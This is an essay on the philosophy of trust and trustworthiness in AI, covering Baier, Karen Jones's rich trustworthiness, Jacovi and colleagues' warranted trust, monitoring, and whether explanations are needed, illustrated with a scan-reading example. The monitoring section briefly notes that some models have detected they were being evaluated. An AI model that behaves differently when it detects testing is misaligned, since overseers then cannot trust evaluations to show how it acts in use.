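# What warranted trust in AI systems requires beyond explanations

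## Trust, reliance and what makes trust warranted

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study trust in artificial intelligence (AI), including when people do, and when they should, depend on systems whose workings they mostly cannot check. Philosophers tend to start from trust between people and extend the idea to other cases. Computer scientists tend to start from a user's decision about whether to trust a system's output. For about a decade, many of them have expected that people could make this decision correctly if they were shown how the system arrived at the output.

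An emergency physician working at night has a scan of a patient's chest. The hospital's AI system has marked the scan as free of blood clots, and no radiologist will look at it before morning. If the physician sends the patient home because of that output, she relies on the system. *Reliance* means acting on the assumption that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. *Trust* is reliance plus a further attitude toward whoever or whatever one relies on, and philosophers dispute what that attitude is. *Trustworthiness* is a property of a system or person that makes trust in it fitting, and it does not depend on how the physician feels. Her trust is *warranted* if she holds it because the system is in fact trustworthy in the relevant respect, which here is finding clots.

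The screen may also show her a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that most influenced the output. That is an attempt at *explainability*, the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's outputs or an account of how it works. A hospital committee may compare the system's readings every month with what radiologists later found. This is *external monitoring*, in which people, institutions or other software check a system.

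### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Baier argues that trusting people means depending on their good will toward you, whereas mere reliance can rest on their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners while no longer trusting the people around them. Those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

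*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that not every breach of trust is a betrayal and that Baier never said it was, though philosophers often shorten her view to that claim. When a defender fails to cover the near post, the goalkeeper feels let down but has not been betrayed. The essay treats trust in experts the same way, and this is the kind of trust closest to the physician's case. If a colleague carelessly misreads the scan, the physician can fairly feel let down, but calling it a betrayal would be an overstatement.

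The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that what trust requires beyond reliance is a commitment by the other party, rather than good will. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you only rely on him, because he has made no commitment to you. But if the two of you have planned to eat together and he turns up with nothing, you can expect an apology.

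An AI that reads scans does not seem to have good will or to have committed itself to anything. The same encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, writing in 1996: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She allowed that firms and government bodies could count as having wills. Newer systems have made the boundary between machinery and agents less obvious. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust and concludes that a tool-like "Scientist AI", of the kind the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed, could be neither honest nor dishonest. Honesty does apply to systems that their designers treat as fitting targets of trust, as some of the people behind Anthropic's model Claude treat it.

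Experimenters distinguish trust from reliance in a more practical way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, which puts them in the same position as Baier's shoppers.

### A definition for AI

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in a way that researchers can use without first settling what software is. The definition starts with vulnerability, in that a user can trust a system only if she sees that using it could, but need not, lead to an outcome that is bad for her. A missed clot is such an outcome. If a radiologist were going to reread the scan within minutes regardless, much less would depend on the system, and the physician would have little to trust it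 with. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, which is a problem for a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues examined the seven datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, and found only two or three tasks that involved enough effort and had enough at stake for the question of trust to arise.

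Next comes what the user trusts the system to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this a *contract*, adapting Hawley's idea of commitment. A contract can cover correct answers, privacy, equal treatment of two groups of patients or any other useful function, and it holds for a context, so a system can be trustworthy on scans like those in its training data and untrustworthy on others. The definitions then run as follows:

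- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract.
- A person trusts the model to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Her aim in trusting is to anticipate that the model will keep the contract under uncertainty.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Otherwise it is unwarranted.
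- She distrusts the model if she perceives it as untrustworthy and so refuses the vulnerability, and this distrust is warranted if the model's untrustworthiness causes it.

A follower of Baier could object that all this describes well-founded reliance rather than trust. Jacovi and colleagues reply that "trust" is the better word because users attribute intentions to AI systems, which they do not do with ordinary tools. This shows that people take something like a trusting attitude toward software, but not that the attitude is fitting, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves say that an AI system has no real intent. The causal idea at the centre of the definition does not depend on the choice of word, so readers who dislike "trust" can substitute "warranted reliance" throughout.

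A polished interface illustrates the causal idea. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a physician who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the system if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others (2018) in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

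This use of "warranted" is narrower than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, where the word covers both justified trust (rational on the evidence) and well-grounded trust (placed in someone trustworthy). The physician who trusts an excellent system because its screen is appealing has well-grounded trust, but that trust is unwarranted on the causal definition. A physician who trusts a system after reading a careful validation study has justified trust, even if the system fails and proves untrustworthy.

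### The manipulation test

If warranted trust is trust caused by a model's trustworthiness, then changing the trustworthiness should change the trust. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a user trusts the model, altering the model's real quality, and measuring trust again. The model can be altered, for instance, by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

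In the hospital, engineers could test the physician's trust by swapping in a version of the scan reader that misses more clots and watching whether she starts to overrule it. The test has to give her enough time and feedback to notice the change. Even the best-founded trust would not fall right after a secret swap, because a good track record takes time to worsen. If she never learns which of the patients she sent home came back with a clot, her trust may fail the test through no fault of her own.

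Ferrario and Loi (2022) raise a more serious problem in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and a causal link between them does not guarantee the right degree of trust. Suppose the old system missed one clot in ten, the degraded system misses four in ten, and the physician goes from accepting 99 outputs in a hundred to accepting 95. Her trust fell when the model's quality fell, so some of it was warranted, but it is still far too high. Ferrario and Loi therefore want trust to be justified as well as warranted. Their addition seems right. Passing the manipulation test is evidence of a connection between trust and trustworthiness, but it is little evidence about whether the physician trusts the system by the right amount.

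### Sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes from a trustworthy model to a user's trust. For *intrinsic* trust, the user must understand how the model actually reached its output, and that reasoning must match her prior ideas of how someone should reach it. They compare this to a patient trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient needn't follow the studies, but she must see that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like on a specialist task gains no intrinsic trust in even the simplest model.

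*Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The user is trusting an evaluation, so the evaluation must be trustworthy too. It might be an expert's opinion, a test set with known answers, or records from actual use. Test sets let evaluators target a particular contract, such as equal accuracy across two populations, but their cases rarely match those that come up later. Records from use are realistic but hard to control. In either case, the labels must be correct, the mix of cases must not drift much over time, and a good score must mean that the system can keep the contract.

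External monitoring supplies the records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. Its six categories cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how the system interacts with people, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects. Tests before release cannot replace monitoring because they mostly take place in controlled settings, a generative model can give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers and concludes that validated methods for monitoring are only beginning to appear.

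But monitoring also seems to destroy trust. If you ask a friend to drive your car straight home and then secretly follow her, you don't trust her. Ferrario and Loi therefore treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They imagine a physician who has used a medical AI many times, learned its error patterns and discussed its logic with the engineers, and who now rightly checks it very little. A naïve enthusiast checks it just as little, but because colleagues praised it or because it is pleasant to use. A careful physician thinks the system is useful only under supervision, and a newcomer who has never used it checks everything.

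Identifying who does the checking mostly resolves the puzzle. When you follow your friend home, your watching replaces the trust you were supposed to place in her. In the hospital, the committee does the monthly comparison, not the physician, so the results can give the physician grounds to stop checking.

### How trust and trustworthiness come apart

Trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the system, so either can exist without the other. The examples of the judge and the driver below come from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021).

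| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The user trusts it** | A physician acts on the scan reader's output because its readings have long agreed with radiologists' findings. | A judge puts great trust in a system for assessing defendants, and the system is racist. |
| **The user does not trust it** | An elderly driver, suspicious of new technology, does not trust a navigation system that works very reliably. | A physician ignores the scan reader because she knows that nobody tested it on patients like hers. |

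Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused. Distrust is appropriate when a system is unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues stress that warranted distrust lets people get some use from an imperfect system, since they can decline its help where it is weak. Trust in a reliable system can still be unwarranted, because a physician may trust a reliable scan reader for the look of its screen rather than for its record.

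### Why explanations became the expected route

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow directly. For the rest, researchers use methods that approximate the model's workings, either for a single output or for the model as a whole. Kästner and colleagues found the assumption that explaining models will produce trust so widespread that they named it the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis and filled most of a page with quotations from papers that endorse it. The hypothesis rests on the idea that we trust what we understand, which *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) states and then questions.

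Explanations also have a practical advantage over a track record, because a user can examine one herself when she has to decide a particular case. Jacovi and colleagues consider explanation uniquely suited to giving general users intrinsic trust, and they suggest that this may partly explain the interest in explainable AI.

According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), the 2016 paper on LIME, one of the first popular explanation methods, presented explanations as a way to help people decide both when to trust a prediction and when not to. Its example was an explanation that exposed a wrong causal relation behind an automated decision. Researchers who set out to raise trust overlook the second use.

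The scan example shows what an explanation leaves open. Suppose the coloured overlay falls on the vessels where a clot would lie. The physician now has some idea of what the output depended on. But this scan is blurred because the patient moved, and she does not know whether the system reads such scans badly. She also cannot simply trust the overlay, because explanations come from algorithms too, and *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* points out that trust in them is desirable only if it is warranted.

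An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows what she is missing. A model is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than a coin toss, but its errors follow a pattern. It is right nine times in ten on one group of cases and one time in ten on a second group of equal size. Anyone who knows which group a case belongs to can make good use of the model, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%. An explanation might reveal the pattern, but so might a confidence score that reliably drops on the second group, without any account of the model's reasoning.

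Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that AI-generated text can be accurate, fluent, well sourced or explainable and still leave users without adequate grounds to rely on it, check it, contest it or set it aside. Warranted trust therefore requires something more of the system and of the institutions around it. For people, Karen Jones's later work suggests part of what is needed: someone worth trusting also knows the limits of her own competence and lets others know what they can count on her for.

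## Karen Jones's account of rich trustworthiness

Jones published "Trustworthiness" in the journal *Ethics* in 2012. A full draft, titled *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, begins with a disagreement among philosophers about the examples they had used to test their theories of trust. They disagreed, for instance, about whether you trust a man or only rely on him if you depend on him because he is afraid of you. Jones saw no principled way to decide whose intuitions to ignore, so she proposed asking what people need the concept of trust for.

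Jones also proposed starting from trustworthiness, which philosophers had mostly neglected. Trust fits the trustworthy as fear fits the dangerous, so a theory of one limits which theories of the other can be right. Fit is weaker than justification, since trust can be well grounded without being justified. Jones leaves open whether people can be justified in trusting someone they doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting the worst, because they hope their trust will make the teenager more responsible.

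### What the concept is for

Jones starts from the fact that people are finite, reflective and social. Because we are finite, we need help, and because we are social, other people are both the main source of help and a serious source of risk. Our ability to reflect affects how we can handle that risk. We can build an embankment against a river, but the river cannot anticipate what we will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's attack and change its behaviour. People can also notice that someone else's plans assume they will act in a certain way, and let this influence what they decide.

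On Jones's account, people who trust others expect them to act partly because they are being depended on. This goes beyond predicting what others will do. Share traders predict one another's behavior, knowing that the others are doing the same, and their profits depend on the result. But no trader expects the others to keep their shares because he is depending on them to.

For example, an emergency physician might send a chest scan to the trainee radiologist on night duty and ask whether it shows clots. She is *counting on* him in Jones's sense, because her plan contains an expectation about him and will go badly if that expectation is false. He knows that she is waiting and may send the patient home based on his answer, and she can expect this knowledge to affect how he works.

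Jones argues that we have the concepts of trust and trustworthiness to pick out and encourage this response to another person's dependence. The concept of reliability is enough for rivers and share traders. She notes that adults raising children draw their attention to the people who are counting on them, and that people sometimes live up to trust they have not yet earned. If so, having the concept of trustworthiness helps make people trustworthy.

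Jones argues against thin theories of trustworthiness, such as that of the social scientist Diego Gambetta. On his view, people are trustworthy if they are likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least does not harm us, whether their motive is vanity, fear or anything else. Jones objects that the people this view groups together have nothing in common except being likely to do the deed, so nobody could have a theory of how to promote trustworthiness. This seems a little too strong, since fines and bonuses promote reliable conduct whatever the motive. Her other objection is harder to answer: Gambetta's definition relates a person to a deed but leaves out whoever is depending on that person.

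### Basic trustworthiness

Jones's 1996 account followed Baier in requiring goodwill, which she broadened to include honesty and conscientiousness. By 2012 she thought this had made the word meaningless. In her new account, a good friend and a conscientious doctor, whatever their deeper motives, both treat "he's counting on me" as a reason to act. Friendship and conscientiousness are *background reason-enabling conditions*, which explain why a person gives that consideration weight.

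People can share a reason but have different grounds for accepting it. Jones adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a college admissions committee agrees to favour applicants with family ties to the college. One member wants the donations, another thinks the college owes it to former students, and a third only wants the committee to reason from shared premises.

Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, quote the published definition of what the draft calls *basic trustworthiness*. B is trustworthy toward A in a domain D if and only if:

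- B is competent in D; and
- if A were to count on B in D, B would treat that fact as "a compelling reason for acting as counted on".

The last clause of the draft has only "reason for action". The published wording is better, because a swindler who learns that you are counting on him also takes this as a compelling reason for action, in his case to steal your money.

Basic trustworthiness relates three things: who is trustworthy, toward whom, and in what domain. The trainee may be trustworthy toward the physician in reading adult chest scans but not in reading children's scans, which he has barely studied. He may also be untrustworthy toward a colleague he dislikes, whose requests he puts off.

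A *compelling* reason is hard to outweigh but not overriding. If the trainee leaves the physician's scan unread because a patient has collapsed in the corridor, he may still have treated the physician's dependence on him as compelling, but not if he leaves it because he wants a coffee. Jones accepts that people will argue over the many cases in between. The trainee also doesn't have to think "she is counting on me" each time he opens a file. Most of his reading is routine, and the thought need only come up when something tempts him away.

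The second condition is hypothetical, so the trainee can be trustworthy even on a night when no scans arrive. But he must be able to tell when someone is counting on him and roughly for what. Otherwise he will either call the wards with unwanted opinions because he thinks everyone is counting on him, or leave urgent scans unread because he rarely notices when someone is.

Jones thinks most people are "almost trustworthy" in many domains. They give weight to other people's dependence on them, but other considerations often outweigh it. Institutions can therefore make people more trustworthy without improving anyone's character, by removing those competing considerations. If the hospital pays the trainee for every scan he reads, he has a reason to rush the physician's scan. A fixed salary would remove that reason.

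### Fear and self-interest

Suppose the trainee is careful with the physician's scans because she has ruined other trainees' careers and he is afraid of her. He follows her expectations closely, perhaps more closely than a friend would. But he is weighing the risk of retaliation, and her expectations matter to him only as a sign of what would provoke it. Jones tests this by removing the threat on one occasion, with his knowledge, while leaving his general fear of her in place. If he would then let the scan wait, her dependence on him was never his reason for being careful.

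Jones treats self-interest in the same way. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that a trustworthy person takes your interests into account because it is in his own interest to do so, usually because he wants the relationship to continue. Hardin's example comes from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant named Trifonov make money together by using army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Hardin could say that Trifonov was trustworthy until the relationship had no future. Jones replies that Trifonov was pursuing profit all along, and for a while he had to repay the officer to keep making it.

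Philosophers disagree about whether fear is compatible with trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Margaret Urban Walker counts "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the compatible motives, provided that people act as they should. If the hospital audited every reading, the physician would get much the same service from a frightened trainee as from a conscientious one. But the frightened trainee would be less reliable when the audit system was down, which matters because much of the point of trusting someone is not having to check their work.

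### Rich trustworthiness

Suppose the trainee has basic trustworthiness toward the physician, but she doesn't know that he does, so she wakes the consultant at home or keeps the patient in overnight. Jones writes that "Unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us". This overstates the loss, because a physician with no other choice would still benefit from the trainee's care. Alfano and Huijts say more carefully that people who need someone to depend on must guess or manage alone, and that the trustworthy person misses out on the credit and resources that come with being trusted.

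The definition of *rich trustworthiness* that they quote from the published article has two clauses. B is richly trustworthy toward A just in case:

- B is willing and able to signal reliably to A the domains in which B is competent and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason; and
- there are at least some domains in which B will respond to A's dependency.

Without the second clause, a man who made it perfectly clear that nobody could count on him for anything would qualify.

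This takes several abilities, including competence in the domain itself, which for the trainee means finding clots. He also needs competence in assessing his own competence, a separate skill, since he could be good at finding clots and have little idea of when he misses them. Jones asks for continual reflective *self-monitoring*, by which people keep track of what they can do and where their competence ends. The trainee may fail at this by claiming competence he lacks, as when he reports no clot on a blurred scan although he has never learned to read blurred scans. He may also hide competence he has, by sending every scan to the consultant, including those he reads well. This second error can look like modesty, but it delays the physician by hours and deprives the consultant of sleep.

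Rich trustworthiness also requires skill in *dependency signalling*, which means letting those who may rely on you know what they can and cannot count on you for. Jones points out that the trainee is signalling before he says anything. The physician takes his badge and his name on the night rota to mean that he can read a scan. Jones calls such socially shared understandings "standing channels", and nobody can opt out of them. A good signaller knows what they are conveying and to whom, and overrides a standing channel when it misleads. In his first week, the trainee should tell the physician that he can rule out a large clot but may miss small ones. If he spent ten years as a specialist abroad before retraining, he should say so too, because the badge understates what he can do.

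Words are not always enough to signal trustworthiness. Jones quotes Baier's remark that people cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, and she wants trustworthy people to show what they can do by acting. A trainee might, for example, ring a physician about an urgent finding before she has thought to ask. Signals can also fail through no fault of the sender. If the physician ignores the trainee because she is prejudiced against people with his accent, Jones says, her failure to recognise his trustworthiness is itself a form of disrespect.

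Finally, the trainee needs the judgment to see what others expect of him. People seldom count on one another to do something precisely specified. The physician asked about clots, but she is counting on him to help her decide whether this patient can safely go home. Seeing this takes background knowledge of how the hospital works, which is why Jones thinks it can be hard to be trustworthy among people from a very different culture. A newcomer may be willing to help but not know when or how.

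Rich trustworthiness requires the same judgment when trust is misplaced. Suppose the physician also asks the trainee which drug to give, and he does not know. He could ignore the question and still have basic trustworthiness, because choosing drugs lies outside his domain. On Jones's account, a richly trustworthy person would tell the physician that he is the wrong person to ask and invite her to withdraw that part of her trust. Jones credits this point to the philosopher Nancy Potter.

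Nobody has to become richly trustworthy alone. Certification boards and watchdogs help to secure people's competence and help them judge it more accurately. When these institutions work properly, they also signal to others what the people they certify can do. Friends can point out strengths and limits we had missed. A colleague might tell the trainee that he tends to see clots that aren't there after about four in the morning, which he would probably never have noticed himself.

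### From people to institutions

Jones's definitions concern one person's trustworthiness toward another. Alfano and Huijts extend them to companies and public bodies, with large energy projects as their main example. They define *global* rich trustworthiness as the same combination of signalling and responsiveness, but toward people in general. It comes in degrees, because no one can be trustworthy toward everybody in everything. They also describe its counterpart in people who trust. An entrepreneur, for example, needs investors who are willing to depend on her, and she can find them more easily if they signal their willingness.

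People in a small group can build goodwill by laughing or grieving together. A government regulator cannot do this with millions of citizens, but it can find someone to vouch for it, which Alfano and Huijts define as accepting accountability if the other party fails. In the hospital, the consultant might tell the physician to rely on the trainee's reading and offer to take the blame if it is wrong. Alfano and Huijts treat this as a reason to trust the trainee, though other evidence may outweigh it. They argue that people who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging competence in it, and that someone who cares that you are depending on her is unlikely to send you to a person she expects to let you down.

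They recommend that institutions give affected people a real say in decisions, provide them with honest, timely information about what they want to know, and have diverse leadership. Some of their evidence comes from studies of attitudes to carbon capture and storage, in which companies bury carbon dioxide underground. In experiments by Terwel and colleagues, respondents trusted the decision-makers more when industry and environmental groups both had a say than when neither did. Giving only one of them a say did not help, even when it was the one people trusted. Also giving the public a say raised trust further. In another of these experiments, companies lost trust when they offered environmental arguments, apparently because the arguments did not match the motives people assumed the companies had.

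These experiments measure trust, so they cannot show that an institution which consults people deserves more of it. Alfano and Huijts themselves warn against consultation as "window dressing". In one Dutch carbon storage project, critics claimed that a professor's unfavourable report had been withheld from decision-makers, and residents' fears about real risks were dismissed as emotional. Alfano and Huijts think citizens treated this way are right to be distrustful.

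Their account fits less well with Jones's where they list concern for reputation among the motives that make people responsive to others. A company that keeps its word because a betrayal would make the news seems to be in the same position as the frightened trainee. It is responding to the risk of bad publicity, and your dependence on it matters only as a sign of that risk. In the draft, Jones similarly objects that the love of esteem makes people only loosely responsive to what others are counting on them to do. Her test, applied strictly, suggests that reputation makes institutions reliable rather than trustworthy, though that reliability may still be valuable to the people who depend on them. To make institutions trustworthy, Jones suggests designing them so that the people in them become conscientious and face fewer conflicts of interest.

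### Objections to the account

One objection is that Jones makes trustworthiness depend on too much awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baier and others hold that we trust people all the time without their knowing it, and people cannot respond to trust they don't know about. The hypothetical wording of Jones's definition largely answers this objection. Jones thinks Kant was probably trustworthy toward the neighbours who used him as a clock, since he was an obliging man and would have given weight to their dependence if he had known of it. But his regular habits were not yet an expression of that trustworthiness. The objection is stronger against a related theory by Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, which requires the person who trusts to make her assumption clear to the person she trusts.

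Katherine Hawley raised the harder problem of when anyone is entitled to expect this kind of response. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, though she has never agreed to it and would hate to have it become a matter of trust. Does his counting on her give her a compelling reason to cook? Jones officially stays neutral on whether such facts are real reasons. She claims only that we all have a strong interest in there being people who treat them as reasons, and she says elsewhere in the draft that refusing trust you never asked for need not be a fault. By the standard of rich trustworthiness, Hawley should at least let her partner know that he should not count on her. But Hawley seems to be right that this standard doesn't settle which expectations were reasonable in the first place.

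Her own solution, that we trust people to keep their commitments, has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after his ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, although the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to disregard that duty, and he felt betrayed when they followed it.

Other philosophers define trustworthiness without reference to motive. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, hold that people are trustworthy with regard to a task to the degree that they are disposed to fulfil their obligations to do it. For example, George usually washes the dishes when it is his job, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is close to the end of a book. Ann skips her turn only during the Eurovision final, so she is more trustworthy about dishes than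 George. How strong the disposition must be for someone to count as trustworthy depends on the context, so a restaurant can expect more of its dishwashers than a parent expects of teenagers.

This account handles degrees of trustworthiness well, and its supporters think it also extends to institutions and AI agents. Whether a machine could meet Jones's conditions is a separate dispute. The account implies that a frightened trainee is trustworthy if his fear is dependable enough. It also cannot count as trustworthy a neighbour who has no obligation to water your plants but would gladly do so if he knew you were counting on him. Simion and Willard-Kyle group Jones's 2012 article with theories that require goodwill, which seems to be a mistake, because the only goodwill she requires is responsiveness to someone's dependence. They also argue that, absent evidence to the contrary, we are entitled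 to trust people to do what an operative norm requires of them. That would explain why the physician may go by the trainee's badge, whereas Jones describes how such channels work without saying when we are entitled to believe them.

Potter holds that full trustworthiness is a virtue, a settled character trait like honesty. Jones disagrees, using the example of a spy who has infiltrated a genocidal army. The spy can be trustworthy toward the army or toward the people fighting it only by letting the other side down. Trustworthiness can therefore conflict with itself, whereas honesty may conflict with justice but never requires a lie. Potter could answer that the spy fails only in trustworthiness toward particular people, which she distinguishes from full trustworthiness. Even if Potter is right, the physician needs to know about the particular kind, namely whether the trainee is trustworthy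 toward her about this scan.

Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, argues that existing theories, including Jones's, give too little guidance on what trustworthy people should do when circumstances change. Suppose you agreed to look after your friends' baby for two hours, they have not come back, and you have a train to catch for an important meeting. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you hardly know, or take her with you to London. Instructions cannot cover every such case. Even a blanket rule like "if you can't deliver the parcel, bring it back to me" fails if someone has attached a bomb to the parcel. Shemmer proposes, roughly, that trustworthy people should do what the person who trusted them would have wanted, given her aim, if she had foreseen the situation.

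If a trainee looking for clots finds none but sees a suspicious shadow on the lung, he should tell the physician, although she never asked about shadows. Jones requires judgment about what others expect, but a compelling reason to act as expected is not much help when nobody expected him to report a shadow. Shemmer presents the proposal for handling such cases as compatible with most theories of trustworthiness, and it seems a natural addition to Jones's.

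### Where explanation comes in

None of Jones's conditions requires the trainee to explain how he reads a scan. She gives explanation a role after a failure, saying that trustworthy people who do not come through have "some excusing explanation for why they did not". The trainee might explain that the scanner sent him another patient's images, so his mistake casts no doubt on his skill, or that he was busy with the patient who had collapsed. Jones notes that people can also hide their untrustworthiness by claiming that something else was more pressing, so the physician still has to decide whether to believe him.

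Alfano and Huijts think that one of the main ways people signal their responsiveness is by being open about how they reason, as well as what they conclude, because this reveals which reasons they find compelling. If the trainee explains that he read the physician's scan first because her patient was waiting to go home, she learns that he gave weight to her dependence on him. The explanation tells her much less about whether he can read a scan blurred by the patient's movement.

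## Arguments over whether trust needs explanations

People who ask an AI system for an explanation usually want to learn how skilled it is so they can decide whether to accept its output.

This hope combines two claims. The first is that explanations are necessary for warranted trust, so the physician cannot have it in a system nobody can explain. The second is that they are sufficient, so a good explanation gives her all the grounds she needs. You can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone who thinks ten years of correct readings would be enough on their own must reject the first claim, but could still think a good explanation would also be enough.

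### Baron's argument against necessity

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but that we shouldn't place those kinds in AI. Baron also argues that the kinds of trust suited to AI don't require explainability.

In an Australian radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron begins with reliance. You can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without examining how it works, by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have, and you can repeat the comparison in other countries. He also imagines finding an alien device that recommends recipes. If the recipes keep suiting your taste, Baron thinks you can reasonably rely on the device even if nobody could explain it in principle. Knowing that someone can explain a device makes it easier to rely on, but he doesn't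 consider this a requirement.

He then describes what he calls moderate kinds of trust. One is the unquestioning attitude, in which you rely on something and stop asking whether you should. Good evidence that the thing works seems enough to make this attitude reasonable, and most people take it toward technology they do not understand. Another is discretionary authority, as when you give a lawyer power of attorney. You let the system make a decision that would otherwise be yours, and you expect it to perform as its makers said it would. If it fails, you may have a complaint against the makers, as with a car under warranty, but the system itself has not wronged you.

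In strong kinds of trust, you expect the other party to have goodwill or a moral commitment, or, on Karen Jones's account, to give weight to the fact that you are counting on them. If you trust a friend in this way to look after your cat, you need some idea of why she would do it. Baron accepts that an AI system would have to be explainable before anyone could reasonably trust it this way. But he doubts that current systems have minds capable of goodwill, so he thinks we should not trust them this way.

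The word "explainability" seems to shift in meaning from understanding the friend's motives to understanding how the scan reader gets from an image to an output. You can learn about your friend's motives without knowing how her brain works, for instance because she once walked through a snowstorm to feed the cat. So it is doubtful that even strong trust requires explainability in the engineers' sense, and Baron may have conceded more than he needed to.

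Baron's position allows for other reasons to want explanations. If a government uses AI to decide that you owe it money, you need an explanation to challenge the decision. Baron also suggests that people may be too comfortable with institutions they do not understand, and that a society that gave up some efficiency for more understandable systems might be morally healthier. These reasons could justify a law requiring explanations even if warranted trust does not depend on them.

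### Fan, Robertson and the track record

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). As Robertson describes the disagreement in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if we have "a sound inductive basis" for doing so, while Fan holds that their opacity disqualifies them from being trusted. Robertson defends Baron, whose case he finds stronger than Fan allows.

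The dispute is over whether a good track record is enough to warrant trust. If it is, opacity is at most an inconvenience, because a physician using the system can learn what she needs from its past readings. But if opacity disqualifies a system, no record, however long, can make up for it.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a good track record is enough for trust. Researchers reported that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their facial features with about 95% accuracy. Durán and Pozzi say that we still could not trust it, because a judge who sentenced someone for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights. This shows that accuracy alone does not settle whether a judge may use a system. But the judge can see the problem without an explanation of the network's workings, just by knowing that its only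 input was a photograph of a face.

Another worry is that any track record might fail to continue. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen raises a version of this worry, and *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) replies that science done entirely by people carries the same risk, because induction can always go wrong. That seems right, since nobody could trust a doctor or a drug if trust required there to be no risk of error.

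Still, the physician needs to know how large the risk is with the scan in front of her. A sound inductive basis has to consist of cases similar enough to hers, and this is harder to get for a system that reads scans than for the alien device. Your taste in food changes slowly and a bad recipe spoils one dinner, whereas the system encounters new scanners and new kinds of patient, and a missed clot can kill. Baron seems to be right that a record can be enough, but finding out which cases this system's record covers takes a lot of work.

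### Transparency and computational reliabilism

Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying reliance on an AI system. The more popular is *transparency*, which usually means showing how the system's inputs lead to its outputs. Nobody can take in the whole state of a large neural network, so researchers settle for partial views. One method measures how much each input influenced an output. In one test, a model had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had 14,000 dollars in capital gains. Only about 2% of people with gains above 10,000 dollars are in the low-income group, so one might suspect that the model was biased against him because of his origins. The analysis showed that other factors, mainly his marital status, family relationship and education, had influenced the output more.

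But the algorithm behind this analysis might leave out something important or favour the bank that uses it. You could examine it with another algorithm, but that one would need examining too. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. One way to stop it is to test the explanations, for example by changing the inputs that supposedly mattered most and seeing whether the output changes. But then you are trusting the explaining algorithm for its track record, which gains little for anyone who wanted explanations because they thought track records were not enough.

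Durán and Pozzi also object that seeing how a model reached an output does not give us a reason to believe the output. We could learn exactly which facial features led the network to classify a man as a criminal and have no more reason than before to think he is one.

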